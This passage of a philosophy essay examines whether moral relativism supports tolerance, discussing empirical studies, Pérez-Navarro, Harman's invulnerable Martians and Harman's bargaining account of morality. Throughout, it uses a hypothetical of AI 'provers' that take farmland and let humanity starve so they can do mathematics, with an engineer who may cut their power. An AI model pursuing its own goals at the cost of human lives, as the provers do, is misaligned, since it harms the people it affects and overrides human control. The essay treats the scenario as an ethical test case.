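Whether relativists tend to be tolerant is a psychological question, separate from the logical question of whether they must be. In 1994, Tilley called the idea that belief in relativism usually produces tolerance "armchair psychology" because he knew of no thorough research behind it. He also doubted the idea, partly because Mussolini claimed that nothing was "more relativistic than Fascist attitudes and activity". Even if the idea were true, he argued, it would make relativism more attractive than its rivals only if the tolerance were genuine rather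 than apathy, and if no plausible form of objectivism had the same effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relies on studies by Wright and her colleagues from 2008 and 2014 for the link between regarding an issue as objective and being less tolerant. Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?* describes a study in which these researchers told participants that another person disagreed with one of their moral judgments. They then measured participants' tolerance of that view, for example by asking how willing they would be to interact with the person.

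However, being willing to interact with someone is not quite the same as leaving them alone. A vegetarian can refuse to have dinner with a butcher without trying to close his shop. It is also unclear whether regarding an issue as objective makes people less tolerant. People tend to regard an issue as objective when they have strong beliefs about it, and those beliefs might themselves make them less tolerant. There is also some evidence that a desire to punish generates objectivist intuitions, in which case the intolerance may come first. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) examines how people evaluate objectivists and relativists in different contexts, and proposes that metaethical judgments serve as signals. If so, some people may call a moral question relative because they want to appear tolerant.

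In *Relativism or tolerance?*, Collier-Spruel, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) measured relativism and tolerance separately. Across three studies, more than 3,200 participants in nine samples filled in new scales for the two traits online, along with measures of 40 other traits. Relativism and tolerance overlapped but had different correlates. More relativist participants tended to have liberal political views, care less about moral values and act on them less. Tolerance was only weakly associated with liberal views, but strongly associated with a broad range of moral values, both liberal and conservative.

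In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, two of the researchers report that 71% of the people who scored low on relativism scored high on tolerance. This counts against the view that objectivists are generally intolerant, although the exact figure depends on the cutoff between high and low scores. The participants were 83% white, with an average age of about 38 to 40, so other populations might differ. The data came from questionnaires, which can show which traits go together but not whether becoming a relativist makes a person more tolerant.

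To find that out, researchers would have to change what people believe and see what happens. Scientific American describes two experiments of roughly this kind. In one, participants led to think of morality in relativist terms were more likely to cheat in a lottery, and to say they would be willing to steal, than participants led to think in objectivist terms. In the other, people exposed to relativist ideas were less likely to donate to charity than people exposed to objectivist ones. But cheating and donating have little to do with tolerance.

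In four studies reported in *Moral Believer or Moral Problem-Solver?*, Zhang, Tong and Peng (2024) found that people considered morality less universal when they saw moral issues presented as practical problems rather than abstract beliefs. These people were also more tolerant of dissenters and less outraged by them, and they did not behave more immorally. It is hard to say how much of this was due to relativism, since someone who thinks of a dispute as a practical problem may simply be more willing to compromise.

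Jesse Prinz claimed in 2007 that accepting relativism makes people more tolerant even though it gives them no reason to be, and he counted this as an advantage of the view. The correlations give his empirical claim some support. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, calling this an advantage assumes that tolerance is in some sense good, and that surely depends on what people are tolerating. The participants in Wright's study had to deal with somebody who held a different opinion. If relativism made the grid engineer slower to cut off the provers, the effect would be disastrous by nearly every human standard, and relativism would have given her no new reason to leave the power on.

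## A quarrel over black pudding and whose moral standard counts

Alice and Beth are choosing a starter to share in a restaurant. Beth says that eating black pudding isn't morally wrong. Her moral standard permits it, but Alice's forbids it, and Alice wonders whether Beth has said something true. In *The Way Things Go*, Pérez-Navarro uses this example to defend relativism against Stace's charge that it would have people tolerate any abomination.

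If moral truth is relative to a standard, Alice needs to know whose standard counts. The engineer at the power grid faces the same question when the provers tell her it is right to let humanity end.

### Three answers to Alice's question

An objectivist thinks there is one fact about whether eating black pudding is wrong, and that Beth has spoken truly only if it isn't wrong, period. If Alice is confident that it is wrong, she should conclude that Beth is mistaken, just as she would if Beth denied that black pudding contains blood.

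Under speaker relativism, which philosophers of language call contextualism, the truth of Beth's sentence depends on the standard in force where she says it, which is her own. Her standard permits black pudding, so her sentence is true, and Alice should say so even though Alice's standard forbids the dish.

According to assessor relativism, whether Beth's sentence is true depends on the standard of the person evaluating it. When Alice evaluates it by her own standard, it is false. If Beth's brother shares Beth's standard, it is true when he evaluates it. No verdict is final, because any number of people might evaluate what Beth said. Pérez-Navarro borrows this idea from John MacFarlane, who did not develop it for moral claims.

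The standard that applies is usually that of the person speaking or evaluating, but it need not be. A tour guide who says "It's wrong to wear shoes in here" may be applying her hosts' standard rather than her own.

Speaker and assessor relativism are both versions of appraiser relativism, on which people judge an act by their own standard, not by the standard of whoever does it. The two views imply the same thing about what Alice should think of black pudding and differ only over what she should say about Beth's sentence.

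### Must Alice suspend judgment?

Pérez-Navarro first argues that objectivism makes Alice intolerant, because she has to put Beth's opinion down to a mistake. Speaker relativism allows her to see the quarrel as a "faultless disagreement", in which neither side has gone wrong. But he thinks it makes her far too tolerant. To show this, he replaces black pudding with female genital mutilation, which Alice's standard condemns and Beth's permits. His argument is roughly this:

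1. Alice says that female genital mutilation is wrong, and Beth says that it isn't.
2. If speaker relativism is correct, each sentence is true if it is true by its speaker's standard, so both are true.
3. Alice wants to know whether the practice is wrong, period, and not whether it is wrong according to this or that standard.
4. Since both sentences are true, she has no basis for preferring hers to Beth's.
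5. Therefore, she has to suspend judgment.

On his view, this is what Stace and other critics really object to, and assessor relativism avoids it. Alice cannot "jump over" her own standard to a position from which Beth's is just as valid. She can recognise that Beth's sentence is true by Beth's standard, and she may revise her own standard after comparing the two. But when she asks whether the practice is wrong, she can only apply the standard she has, so assessor relativism does not even allow her to suspend judgment.

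The argument against speaker relativism fails at the fourth step. Harman explains why in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, a reply to two critics. He imagines Jack, who says within a vegetarian moral framework that eating meat is wrong, and Jill, who says within a different framework that it isn't. Harman counts both remarks as true. He argues that this doesn't commit him to a contradiction, because relative claims, like claims with words such as "I", are exempt from the natural principle that "Eating meat is wrong" is true if and only if eating meat is wrong. If Jack says "I am sick", his remark can be true without Harman being sick. If Jill says from Saturn that Harman is moving, he can accept that she is right relative to Saturn and still judge that he is sitting still.

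Alice can similarly grant that Beth's sentence is true as Beth means it and still say that genital mutilation is wrong. The truth of Beth's sentence gives Alice no reason to withdraw her claim or suspend judgment about the practice. When she asks whether it is wrong, she applies her own standard, just as an assessor relativist would. If people can judge only by their own standards, this applies to speaker relativists too.

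Pérez-Navarro also means his argument to cover a subtler kind of speaker relativism, on which Alice and Beth mean the same thing by "wrong" and only the truth of what they say varies with the standard. The reply works here too. Suppose someone writes "It is snowing" in a letter in January. A reader in July can agree that the letter was accurate without wondering whether it is snowing now.

But if Beth's and Alice's sentences are both true as each means them, it is hard to see what they disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes a version of this problem that Jussi Suikkanen raised in 2024. Utilitarians think it right to push a man off a footbridge to his death if this saves five others, and Kantians think it wrong. Both sides can agree that pushing him is right relative to the utilitarian framework and wrong relative to the Kantian one. If rightness is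 nothing more than this, they no longer seem to disagree.

This looks like a more serious problem for speaker relativism than suspension of judgment does. Speaker relativists can answer that people also disagree about what to do. Alice and Beth are sharing a starter, so they cannot both get their way. The same would be true of a utilitarian and a Kantian standing together on the footbridge. This answer probably does not capture everything people mean by moral disagreement, but it does capture conflicts in which somebody has to decide whether to interfere.

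The claim that assessor relativism forbids suspending judgment also seems too strong. Alice's standard might forbid only food from animals that suffered, and she may not know how this pig lived. Assessor relativism rules out one reason for suspending judgment, which is that the answer differs under someone else's standard.

People can suspend judgment about a practice without tolerating it. A hospital that can't decide whether a new operation is ethical may stop its surgeons from performing it until it decides.

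Pérez-Navarro thinks that objectivists face a dilemma. If an objectivist takes her own standard to be the objectively correct one, she must think herself infallible. If she admits that her standard could be wrong, all her moral opinions are provisional, and she ought to suspend judgment until she attains "God's point of view", which she never will. But being fallible doesn't require suspending judgment. Alice might be wrong about what black pudding contains, but after reading the label she can be confident that it contains blood. An objectivist who admits that she is fallible can be just as confident that genital mutilation is wrong. People therefore don't need assessor relativism, or any other kind of relativism, to avoid suspending judgment.

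### How a relativist can call Beth's claim false

A speaker relativist still has to talk a little strangely, since people don't normally say things like "What you say is true, Beth, but eating black pudding is wrong." Harman suggests a way around this in the third chapter of *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a book he wrote with Judith Jarvis Thomson. A moral relativist could introduce a "projectivist" terminology, which is not relative and lets him assess both Jack's and Jill's claims by his own moral framework.

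In such a language, Alice talks as if her standard were the only one. She can call Beth's claim false, and Beth can call Alice's claim false. Both can talk this way and remain relativists, provided they remember that each is projecting a standard the other does not share.

In *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions*, Björnsson describes a similar strategy, which he calls "quasi-absolutism". Relativists can borrow it from philosophers who think that moral judgments are attitudes such as disapproval. These philosophers need to explain why people think that torture would be wrong even if nobody disapproved of it. They answer that someone who condemns torture does so because of what it does to the victim and to society, not because of her own disapproval. Even if she had no objection to torture, the victim would suffer just as much, so she condemns it in that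 imagined case too.

Some philosophers who think of themselves as realists may need the strategy as well. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, considers the view that calling something wrong ascribes to it the property of being disapproved of. Critics say this amounts to relativism. If Fred disapproves of lying and Susan doesn't, then Fred's judgment that lying is wrong and Susan's judgment that it isn't both seem true. Streumer replies that the relevant disapproval could be that of the person who assesses the judgment. Fred will then count his own judgment as true and Susan's as false, and Susan will do the reverse. Nobody will count both as true, because that would require incompatible attitudes to lying.

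Suppose the provers persuade every human that theorems matter more than people, or they outlive us, so that nobody with a human standard is left. A relativist living now does not have to say that the end of humanity would then become right, because she is judging that future by the standard she has today. If she objects to the end of humanity because billions of people would starve, her objection still applies when nobody is left to make it.

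Björnsson remarks in a footnote that the difference between speaker and assessor relativism seems largely notational. That may be too quick, because it is a real question what people mean when they call a moral claim true. But Harman treats this as a question for the philosophy of language. He sees moral relativism as primarily a claim about right and wrong themselves, much as relativity about simultaneity is a claim about events and not about the word "simultaneous". In practice, it makes little difference which of the two views Alice accepts, since she can condemn eating black pudding on either.

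### Judging an act by the doer's standard

Under agent relativism, by contrast, "eating black pudding is wrong" is incomplete until we know who is eating. Alice has to judge Beth's eating by Beth's standard, because Beth is the one eating. Beth therefore does nothing wrong when she eats black pudding, though Alice would do wrong if she ate some herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that appraiser relativism is more common than agent relativism, and that Harman's account of inner judgments, which concern what someone morally ought to do, combines the two. But agent relativism looks like the better starting point for an argument for tolerance. An appraiser relativist can say that Beth's claim is true as Beth means it but that she is still acting wrongly. If Alice is an agent relativist, she may find the dish disgusting and wish that Beth would order the soup, but she has to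 admit that Beth is doing nothing wrong, because the only standard that applies to Beth's conduct permits it.

Bennigson (1999), in *The Truth in Vulgar Relativism*, uses agent relativism to argue for tolerance. According to Ressler, he takes the distinction between agent and appraiser relativism from the philosopher David Lyons, and combines agent relativism with principles that people already find plausible about when they may interfere with one another. Ressler does not spell these principles out. With a simple principle of this kind, the argument could go as follows:

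1. Whether an act is wrong depends on the standard of the person who does it.
2. Beth's standard permits eating black pudding.
3. So Beth does nothing wrong when she eats black pudding.
4. It is wrong to interfere with people who are doing nothing wrong.
5. Therefore, it is wrong for Alice to interfere with Beth.

Williams complained that vulgar relativists use "wrong" in a non-relative sense when they forbid interference. This argument doesn't have to. If Alice snatches the plate away, the snatching is her act, so according to agent relativism, her own standard determines whether it is wrong. The fourth premise therefore only has to be part of Alice's standard, not true for everyone. It may well be part of her standard, since many people accept something like it.

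But the argument then gives people whose standard lacks the fourth premise, such as Callcut's warriors, no reason to be tolerant. A reader who wrote to the website AskPhilosophers (2010) noticed this, arguing that if relativism implies that it isn't wrong for a man to beat his wife because he believes God allows it, it also implies that it isn't wrong for his neighbour to call the police, or to protect her by force if necessary. An agent relativist should agree, as long as the neighbour's own standard permits this.

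*Moral relativism and tolerance*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, suggests that agent relativism leaves people exactly as tolerant as their society's code is.

Bennigson's argument suggests, however, that adopting agent relativism can make someone more tolerant without changing her moral code. Suppose Alice used to be an objectivist who believed that Beth did wrong by eating black pudding. Alice also accepted the fourth premise, but it didn't protect Beth, because it only protects people who are doing nothing wrong. When Alice becomes an agent relativist, she concludes that Beth is doing nothing wrong after all, so the principle she already held now requires her to leave Beth alone.

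### Is it relativism that supports tolerance here?

Ressler suggests that if an argument needs additional principles to get from relativism to tolerance, those principles, rather than relativism, may be mainly responsible for the conclusion. To test this, he asks whether the same principles would support tolerance when combined with mere disagreement about what is right. Bennigson raises this problem for an argument of Wong's, and Ressler is not sure that Bennigson's own argument escapes it.

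With the fourth premise as stated, it does escape. If Alice is an objectivist and disagrees with Beth, she thinks Beth is doing wrong, so the premise does not apply and mere disagreement does not lead to tolerance. Agent relativism is needed for the premise to apply to Beth.

But not every plausible principle about interference refers to wrongdoing. Tilley suggests one that refers mainly to harm. Under it, we should interfere with an act only if the act seriously violates someone's autonomy or causes significant injury, the act is not done to defend an innocent person, and our interference would probably remedy the harm. He does not insist on the details, only that an objectivist could accept such a principle. Relativism makes no difference to how this principle applies. Alice should leave Beth alone whether or not Beth is doing wrong, because eating black pudding injures no one else. The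 neighbour may protect the beaten wife whether or not her husband is doing wrong by his own standard.

Ressler's worry therefore counts against only some versions of the argument, and we need to know whether people accept a principle like the fourth premise. They probably do not accept it without qualification. Suppose a sleepwalking man attacks his sister with a carving knife. He is doing nothing wrong, but she may surely knock the knife out of his hand or lock him in the kitchen, both of which the unqualified premise would forbid. It is more controversial whether she may kill him if nothing else will save her.

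A defender of the argument could reply that a sleepwalker isn't acting, whereas the provers know what they are doing and are acting rightly by their own code. The case of two shipwrecked sailors avoids this objection. They reach a plank that will carry only one of them, and each is trying to survive. It is at least plausible that neither does wrong by holding on. It would be strange to tell one sailor that he must let go because the other is doing nothing wrong, since the same could be said to the other sailor, and then both would have to drown.

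People should sometimes give way to a threat that does no wrong. If engineers open a sluice to save a town and this floods a farmer's field, perhaps the farmer should not stop them. But he has a reason to give way by his own standard, because it also values the townspeople's lives. Agent relativism gives humans no such reason to give way to the provers. It implies that the provers do no wrong when they take the wheat fields, but only because their code permits it, and humans need not see any good in the result.

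People therefore probably accept something closer to the principle that it is wrong to interfere with people who are doing nothing wrong, unless they threaten others with serious harm. This principle protects Beth from Alice, at least if pigs don't count among the others, but it doesn't protect the provers from humans, even though agent relativism implies that the provers do nothing wrong. Someone could still hold that humans must not defend themselves against a threat that does no wrong, but that demanding moral view would need its own defence.

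### What a human may say to the provers

Suppose the provers announce that letting humanity end is right. By their own code this is true, as long as they can prove more on the land without humans than with them. But they haven't specified who lets humanity end, and this matters to an agent relativist, who judges each act by the standard of whoever does it. The provers' code applies if they do it by taking the wheat fields, but if the engineer does it by leaving the power on, her own standard applies, and she cannot excuse herself by citing theirs. The people who build the provers are also judged by their own standard, so a law against building provers would interfere with acts that are wrong by that standard, unless the builders really do accept a morality that permits human extinction.

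The table below shows what a human living now could say if her standard condemns the end of humanity. "The act" is the provers' taking of the land, and the last column is about interfering with the provers themselves.

| View | The claim that letting humanity end is right | The act | Does non-interference follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | False for everyone, if she is right about morality | Wrong, whatever the provers' code permits | No |
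| Speaker relativism | True as the provers mean it | Wrong, by her standard | No |
| Speaker relativism with Harman's projectivist terminology | False, in that terminology | Wrong | No |
| Assessor relativism | False when she assesses it, true when the provers do | Wrong, by her standard | No |
| Agent relativism alone | True of the provers' conduct, false of her own | Not wrong, though a disaster for humans | No; her own standard determines whether she may resist |
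| Agent relativism, plus a ban on interfering with anyone who does no wrong | As in the row above | Not wrong | Yes, if her own standard includes the ban without exceptions |
| Agent relativism, plus the same ban with an exception for serious threats | As in the row above | Not wrong | No |

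## Harman's invulnerable Martians

Agent relativism implies that the provers do nothing wrong if their own code permits what they do. Harman reaches a similar conclusion about imaginary Martians, but his argument doesn't depend on what their code permits, or on whether they have one. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, he asks his students to suppose that Martians land on Earth and that none of our weapons can hurt them. They don't care about human beings at all and have no reason to refrain from harming us. Might it still be true that they morally ought to refrain?

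Harman thinks the Martians have no reason to leave us alone. Their invulnerability helps make this believable, since they would have a self-interested reason to leave us alone if we could hit back. The rest of his reasoning goes back to his 1975 paper, "Moral Relativism Defended".

### What an inner judgment presupposes

In that paper, Harman discusses what he calls inner judgments. These say that someone morally ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. He argues that such a judgment implies that the person has reasons that could move them to act, and that the speaker endorses those reasons. If a mother tells her son that he ought to keep his promise to his sister, she assumes that he cares at least a little about his sister or about keeping his word. Harman traces these shared concerns to an implicit agreement between people, but the argument about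 the Martians doesn't need that claim. It goes roughly like this:

1. If it would be wrong of someone to do something, they have a reason not to do it.
2. People have a reason to do something only if it comes from their own goals, desires or intentions.
3. Nothing the Martians want or intend gives them a reason to spare humans.
4. Therefore, it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm humans.

Harman thinks the same can be true of human beings. He imagines a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who learned as a child to honour the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager named Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we told him he ought not to do it, he would laugh. We could give him a reason to stop by warning him that he will probably get caught, but not a moral one. Harman considers it a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill Ortcutt.

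He also finds it odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the extermination of the Jews, because this sounds too weak. To rule out the enormity of the crime as the explanation, Harman compares Hitler with Stalin as an admirer might imagine him. This Stalin foresaw that his policies would kill millions, dreaded it, and went ahead in anguish because he believed that the alternative was even worse. Harman finds it less odd to say that this Stalin ought not to have done it, although he killed millions too. Harman thinks the difference is that this Stalin felt the force of the reasons against what he did, whereas they could not have moved Hitler.

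The comparison somewhat supports Harman's explanation, but it doesn't show whether moral reasons could have moved the real Hitler. If a biographer found that he had suppressed some doubts, Harman would have to allow that it was wrong of him to act as he did. No such discovery is possible about the Martians, because Harman stipulates that they have no reason to spare us.

### Three conversations about the Martians

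Harman used a question about the Martians, which anyone can understand, to test whether people are relativists. The philosopher Stephen Stich had wondered whether relativism is more common in some cultures than in others, but he complained in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* that he couldn't test this, because Harman explained relativism in terms of "assigning truth conditions", and a first-year student would have no idea what that meant.

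Harman describes three ways in which the conversation can go. He doesn't name the students, so call them Nora, Omar and Petra.

Nora says straight away that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Harman takes this as strong evidence that she is a relativist.

Omar says that it would be wrong of the Martians to do it, and that they have a moral reason not to. Harman reminds him that they have no reason at all not to, and Omar concedes that they have no moral reason either. Harman then asks whether it can be wrong of them if they have no reason to refrain, and Omar concedes that it can't. Harman is inclined to think that only a relativist could have this conversation.

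Petra begins as Omar does. But when Harman reminds her that the Martians have no reason to refrain, she replies that she thought he meant only that they had no self-interested reason. She doesn't see how they could have no moral reason. Harman takes this as very strong evidence that she is not a relativist.

He seems right about Petra, but his diagnosis of Omar is doubtful, because Omar may only have been following instructions. An objectivist who believes that every rational being has a reason not to harm people can still suppose, when a teacher asks, that the Martians have none, just as one can work out what would follow if seven were even.

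A fourth student could agree that the Martians have no reason to refrain but insist that they would still be acting wrongly, because of what they would do to their victims. Harman's test has no category for her, since he assumes that a moral demand applies only to someone who has strong reasons to follow it. The test may therefore be better at showing what people think about reasons than at distinguishing relativists from objectivists.

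### Stopping an enemy without blaming him

Even if Harman is right about the Martians, humans can still object to them. He rules out only inner judgments, which imply that the agent had a reason to act differently, and he still allows negative judgments that don't imply this. He says in the 1975 paper that if beings from outer space attacked us, we would naturally resist and regard them as terrible enemies whom we must repel and even destroy. He is also willing to call the Murder, Incorporated employee a criminal whom the police should hunt down, and to call Hitler evil.

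Harman also distinguishes several meanings of "They ought not to go around killing people". It could mean that we wouldn't expect them to do it, that it is against their interests, that it is a terrible thing that they do it, or that it is wrong of them to do it. His argument rules out only the last. A human can still say that it is terrible for Martians to kill people, since she is evaluating a situation and making no claim about the Martians' reasons. In 1975 Harman left open whether such evaluations are relative too. If they are, a human can make them by her own standard.

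Harman's conclusion also doesn't imply that the Martians act rightly. "It was right of them to harm us" is an inner judgment too, and anyone who made it would be endorsing the Martians' reasons. Neither "right" nor "wrong" applies to a hurricane that flattens a village. So the Martians don't gain a permission that humans would have to respect.

Humans do lose a ground for blame, if blaming the Martians means holding it against them that they had good reason to spare us and attacked us anyway. But humans can still have reason to resist. The sleepwalker's sister can knock the knife out of his hand without blaming him, and humans similarly have reason to stop the Martians because of what the Martians would do to them. Harman's argument also doesn't affect "We ought to defend our children", which is an inner judgment about humans, who do have reasons to defend their children. If the Martians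 are truly invulnerable, resistance may be futile, but that doesn't give humans a duty to tolerate them.

Blame may still matter for punishment. If someone deserves punishment only for ignoring reasons they had, humans could fight the Martians but could not justifiably punish them once the danger was over.

Harman points out that a group's morality can limit what its members may do to outlaws and enemies. If ours forbids torturing prisoners, we ought not to torture a captured Martian, whatever the Martian would do to us. He also notes that people sometimes say, for political effect, that an opponent is beyond the reach of moral reasons, to suggest that nobody need listen to him. We can stipulate that imaginary Martians don't care about us, but a claim that some actual group doesn't care needs evidence.

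### Petra's objection

Petra would reject the second premise of Harman's argument. She thinks the Martians have a moral reason to spare us, no matter what they want. Kantians agree, since they believe reason itself can move people to act. In 1975 Harman assumed they were wrong and put off a full discussion.

In his 1978 paper, Harman considers a reply he found in William Frankena's work. According to this reply, "reason" can mean either a motivating reason, which could move a person to act, or a justifying reason, which is a reason to think that one ought to act. Petra could then say that the Martians have a justifying reason to spare us even though nothing will motivate them to.

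Harman replies that he sees no independent evidence that the word is ambiguous. He also thinks the explanation of justifying reasons is circular. In his view, believing that one ought to act just amounts to believing that one has reasons for acting. If these are justifying reasons, then thinking one ought to spare humans is just thinking one has a reason to think one ought to spare them, which explains nothing.

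The charge of circularity looks fair against Frankena, but Petra doesn't have to define reasons as he does. She could say that a reason is a fact that counts for or against doing something. The fact that a blow would hurt a child counts against striking the child, no matter who is about to strike. Harman would ask what makes this a reason for the Martians, who could know all the facts, think perfectly clearly and still not be moved. He hasn't shown that she needs an answer that would satisfy him, though she may not have one.

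She could instead argue that the Martians would be moved if they were fully rational. Michael Smith holds a view of this kind, and *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* explains why it is vulnerable to Harman's examples. On Smith's view, there seem to be moral facts only if everyone, when fully rational, would agree about how they want people to behave. One fully rational criminal with no desire to spare people outside his organisation would prevent this agreement. The paper argues that Smith's response to Harman's criminal is inadequate. The Martians look like an even harder case, because the criminal at least shares a human nature with his victims.

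Harman suspected that his disagreement with objectivists went deeper than any of these arguments. According to *Naturalism, Absolutism, Relativism*, he thought the two sides had different attitudes to naturalism, roughly the view that morality has to fit into the world science describes. He believed that naturalism decisively favours the view that basic moral demands apply only to some people. If the disagreement comes from these different attitudes, thinking harder about Martians probably won't settle it.

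However, we can answer the question about tolerance without settling whether Petra is right. If she is, it is wrong of the Martians to attack us, and we can blame them as well as fight them.

### Lomasky's objection

In *Harman's Moral Relativism* (1979), Loren Lomasky rejects the first premise. He agrees that it is odd to tell the Murder, Incorporated employee that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but thinks Harman gives the wrong explanation.

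Some moral judgments do make no sense. If a friend runs over a pedestrian, we can tell him that he ought not to have done it, although we may have to take this back if his brakes failed. Telling his car the same thing would make no sense. Lomasky also imagines a stranger in a park who frightens a small boy by stroking his hair. The boy's father berates the man until someone explains that, because of brain damage, he cannot understand that he might scare a child. The father should then stop saying that the man acted wrongly, though he may think that the man needs a keeper.

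Lomasky argues that the gangster is different. If someone tells him, "You ought to go and kill Ortcutt, because that's your job", he will understand and agree, and it may even spur him on. Lomasky reasons that if it makes sense to tell him he ought to do it, it should also make sense to tell him he ought not to.

It also makes sense to tell other people that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt. Lomasky imagines a Kantian who is horrified by murder but also believes that people should keep their promises, and who knows that the gangster agreed to kill Ortcutt. If she respects our moral views, hearing our judgment could help her. Lomasky concludes that telling the gangster himself is odd only because people make moral judgments mainly to influence what others do, and nothing we say will influence him.

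Harman could answer that "You ought to kill Ortcutt" appeals to the gangster's loyalty to the family, while "You ought not to" appeals to a concern for Ortcutt that the gangster lacks, so the first could make sense even if the second doesn't. Lomasky anticipates a reply like this and objects that Harman uses what sounds odd as evidence for relativism, so he can't use relativism to explain away the examples that sound fine.

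Harman did respond to Lomasky, but on other matters. In *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980), Harman argued that belief in natural rights is compatible with relativism and has no other plausible foundation. In *Relativism and Rights* (1980), Lomasky disputed both this and Harman's explanation of why people think harming others is worse than failing to help them. Neither dispute is about the logic of inner judgments.

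Harman's 1978 paper predates Lomasky's article but contains a partial answer. Harman grants that many people may assume, when they use moral words, that whatever is wrong for one person is wrong for anyone in a similar situation. He recommends that people who come to reject this assumption change how they use the words, much as Einstein changed how physicists use "simultaneous". On this account, it doesn't matter if most people are happy to say that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt. But then the fact that some people find saying so odd doesn't give Harman much support for relativism either.

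Lomasky seems right that we can sensibly say of the gangster that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, but his explanation does not cover everything. Nora is talking to her teacher, not to the Martians, when she says that it would not be wrong of them to harm us. She can't be saying this merely because it is useless to lecture Martians.

### The provers

The provers have a moral code, so they are more like Lomasky's gangster than his car. On Lomasky's view, a member of parliament can tell her colleagues that the provers ought not to take the wheat fields, even though telling the provers would be a waste of time.

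On Harman's view, the engineer at the power grid can't say that the provers ought to spare us if they have no reason to. But she can make a relative judgment about them. Harman's example is someone who says that a Christian ought to turn the other cheek, then adds that he himself proposes to hit back. The engineer can likewise tell the provers, "By your code you ought to cover the wheat fields. I propose to cut the power." She is reporting what their code requires without endorsing it or promising to respect it.

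The provers are not invulnerable, so they have a reason to leave humans alone while the engineer controls the grid. This is like the gangster's reason to avoid the police, and it will disappear when the provers have their own power stations. Harman also allows that a moral demand can apply to someone who fails to accept it only because of ignorance or bad reasoning. If human mathematicians could find proofs the provers would miss, the provers have a reason to keep some mathematicians alive, even if they don't know this. But they would have no such reason to spare a baker who can't do mathematics, and correcting their mistakes would not give them one.

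Suppose instead that the AI successors with a wide range of human values, who keep their promises and look after one another, had starved the last humans to make room for themselves. If those values included some concern for human life, it would make sense even on Harman's view to say that this was wrong of them.

### The people who build them

Harman mentions Thomas Nagel's observation that we wouldn't normally say a hurricane ought not to have killed fifty people just because it was terrible that they died. But we might say it if we thought the authorities should have had an evacuation plan. Similarly, human engineers built the provers, so a person who says the provers ought never to have taken the wheat fields may really be criticising the people who made it possible.

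Harman's argument does not excuse the engineers who would build the provers. They have friends and children who need to eat, and most of them presumably accept that they should not kill people. So they have reasons not to build the provers, and it makes sense to say that building them would be wrong. The engineers can't defend themselves by saying that the provers do no wrong. People blame a mechanic who knowingly sends out a car with faulty brakes, even though they don't blame the car when it hits a pedestrian.

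An engineer might reply that he has thought about it and no longer believes that human survival matters. Harman discusses two slave-owning societies that help with this case. In one, the owners accept moral principles that count against slavery, but they hide the conflict from themselves with a myth that slaves are less than human. Harman thinks we can say it was wrong of these owners to keep slaves, because we are appealing to principles they share. In the other society, nothing in the owners' morality counts against slavery. Harman thinks we can call that society unjust but can't say it was wrong of its members to own slaves.

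An engineer who expects others to respect his life and property, and who would be outraged if somebody poisoned his town's water, is like the owners in the first society. He shares principles with his critics, and they can ask him why those principles stop applying when everyone is a victim. He may have an answer, but he can't say that their criticism doesn't apply to him.

An engineer could care about nobody and accept no principle that counts against human extinction. On Harman's view, he would be like the Murder, Incorporated employee, and it would not be wrong of him to build the provers. But Harman distinguishes moral demands from legal ones, which apply to people whether or not they have a compelling reason to obey. A law against building provers would apply to this engineer, and the police could enforce it without persuading him that he ought to care.

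## Harman's strong and weak parties

Harman thinks the shared concerns that moral judgments appeal to come from an implicit agreement between people. In his sense, the members of a group agree when each intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to as well. Nobody has to sign anything or remember agreeing. The intention may be no more than a habit, and people may struggle to put the principles into words, just as the members of an orchestra can play together without being able to state all the rules they follow.

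People with different interests reach such agreements by tacit bargaining. In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (1983), Harman borrows an example from David Hume in which two people in a rowing boat adjust to each other until they row at the same rate. That rate is usually between the ones they would each have preferred.

### Why harming seems worse than not helping

Harman's main evidence for this theory is a puzzle about ordinary morality. Most people think a doctor must not cut up one patient and use his organs to save five others, although they also think she should help as many patients as she can. So they treat the duty not to harm as stronger than the duty to help. This would be hard to explain if morality came from sympathy, since sympathy for the five should outweigh sympathy for the one.

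Harman's solution is that morality is a compromise between people with different amounts of power and wealth. All of them benefit if everyone tries not to harm anyone else. But the rich and strong would have to provide most of the help under a strong duty of mutual aid and would get little in return, so they resist it, and the parties settle on a weaker duty.

In an invented example, a strong party produces 12 units of goods a year in peacetime and a weak party produces 6. Without a pact, the strong party seizes 2 units from the weak one but loses 4 to raids and the cost of guards. The weak party loses those 2 units and another 2 in the fighting. A pact of mutual aid forbids them to harm each other and also requires the strong party to give the weak one 3 units.

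| Arrangement | Strong party | Weak party |
|---|---|---|
| No pact | 10 | 2 |
| Mutual non-harm | 12 | 6 |
| Mutual aid | 9 | 9 |

The strong party accepts non-harm because it gets 12 units under that pact and 10 without one. The weak party would prefer mutual aid, but the strong party would do better with no pact, so it refuses. Both pacts produce a total of 18 units, so someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer either.

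Lomasky objects that if the rich cared only about themselves, they would reject even a weak duty of charity, yet most people think the well-off have some duty to help. One possible answer is that the weak party can bargain for aid. The strong party gains 2 units from non-harm, so the weak party could refuse to stop its raids unless it also received 1 unit of aid. The strong party would still have 11 units, compared with 10 without an agreement. But a party with only 2 units probably can't hold out for long, which may be why the duty to help is weak.

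Lomasky also objects, borrowing from Christopher New, that strength and wealth don't always go together. A man who is strong but poor loses by promising not to rob a neighbour who is weak but rich. Harman replied that "The rich can afford armies". Lomasky answered that the poor are usually more numerous, which also gives them strength, so it is hard to say in general how the bargain would turn out.

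The doctor case also gives Harman less support than it seems to. Lomasky points out that rich and poor are about equally likely to suffer from degenerative diseases, so they should find it easier to agree about redistributing organs than about redistributing money. They might even agree to let doctors kill one patient to save five, since someone who could turn out to be any of the six patients is five times as likely to be saved as killed. They might still refuse because nobody would dare go to hospital, but then that fear would explain the ban on cutting up patients, not a compromise between the strong and the weak.

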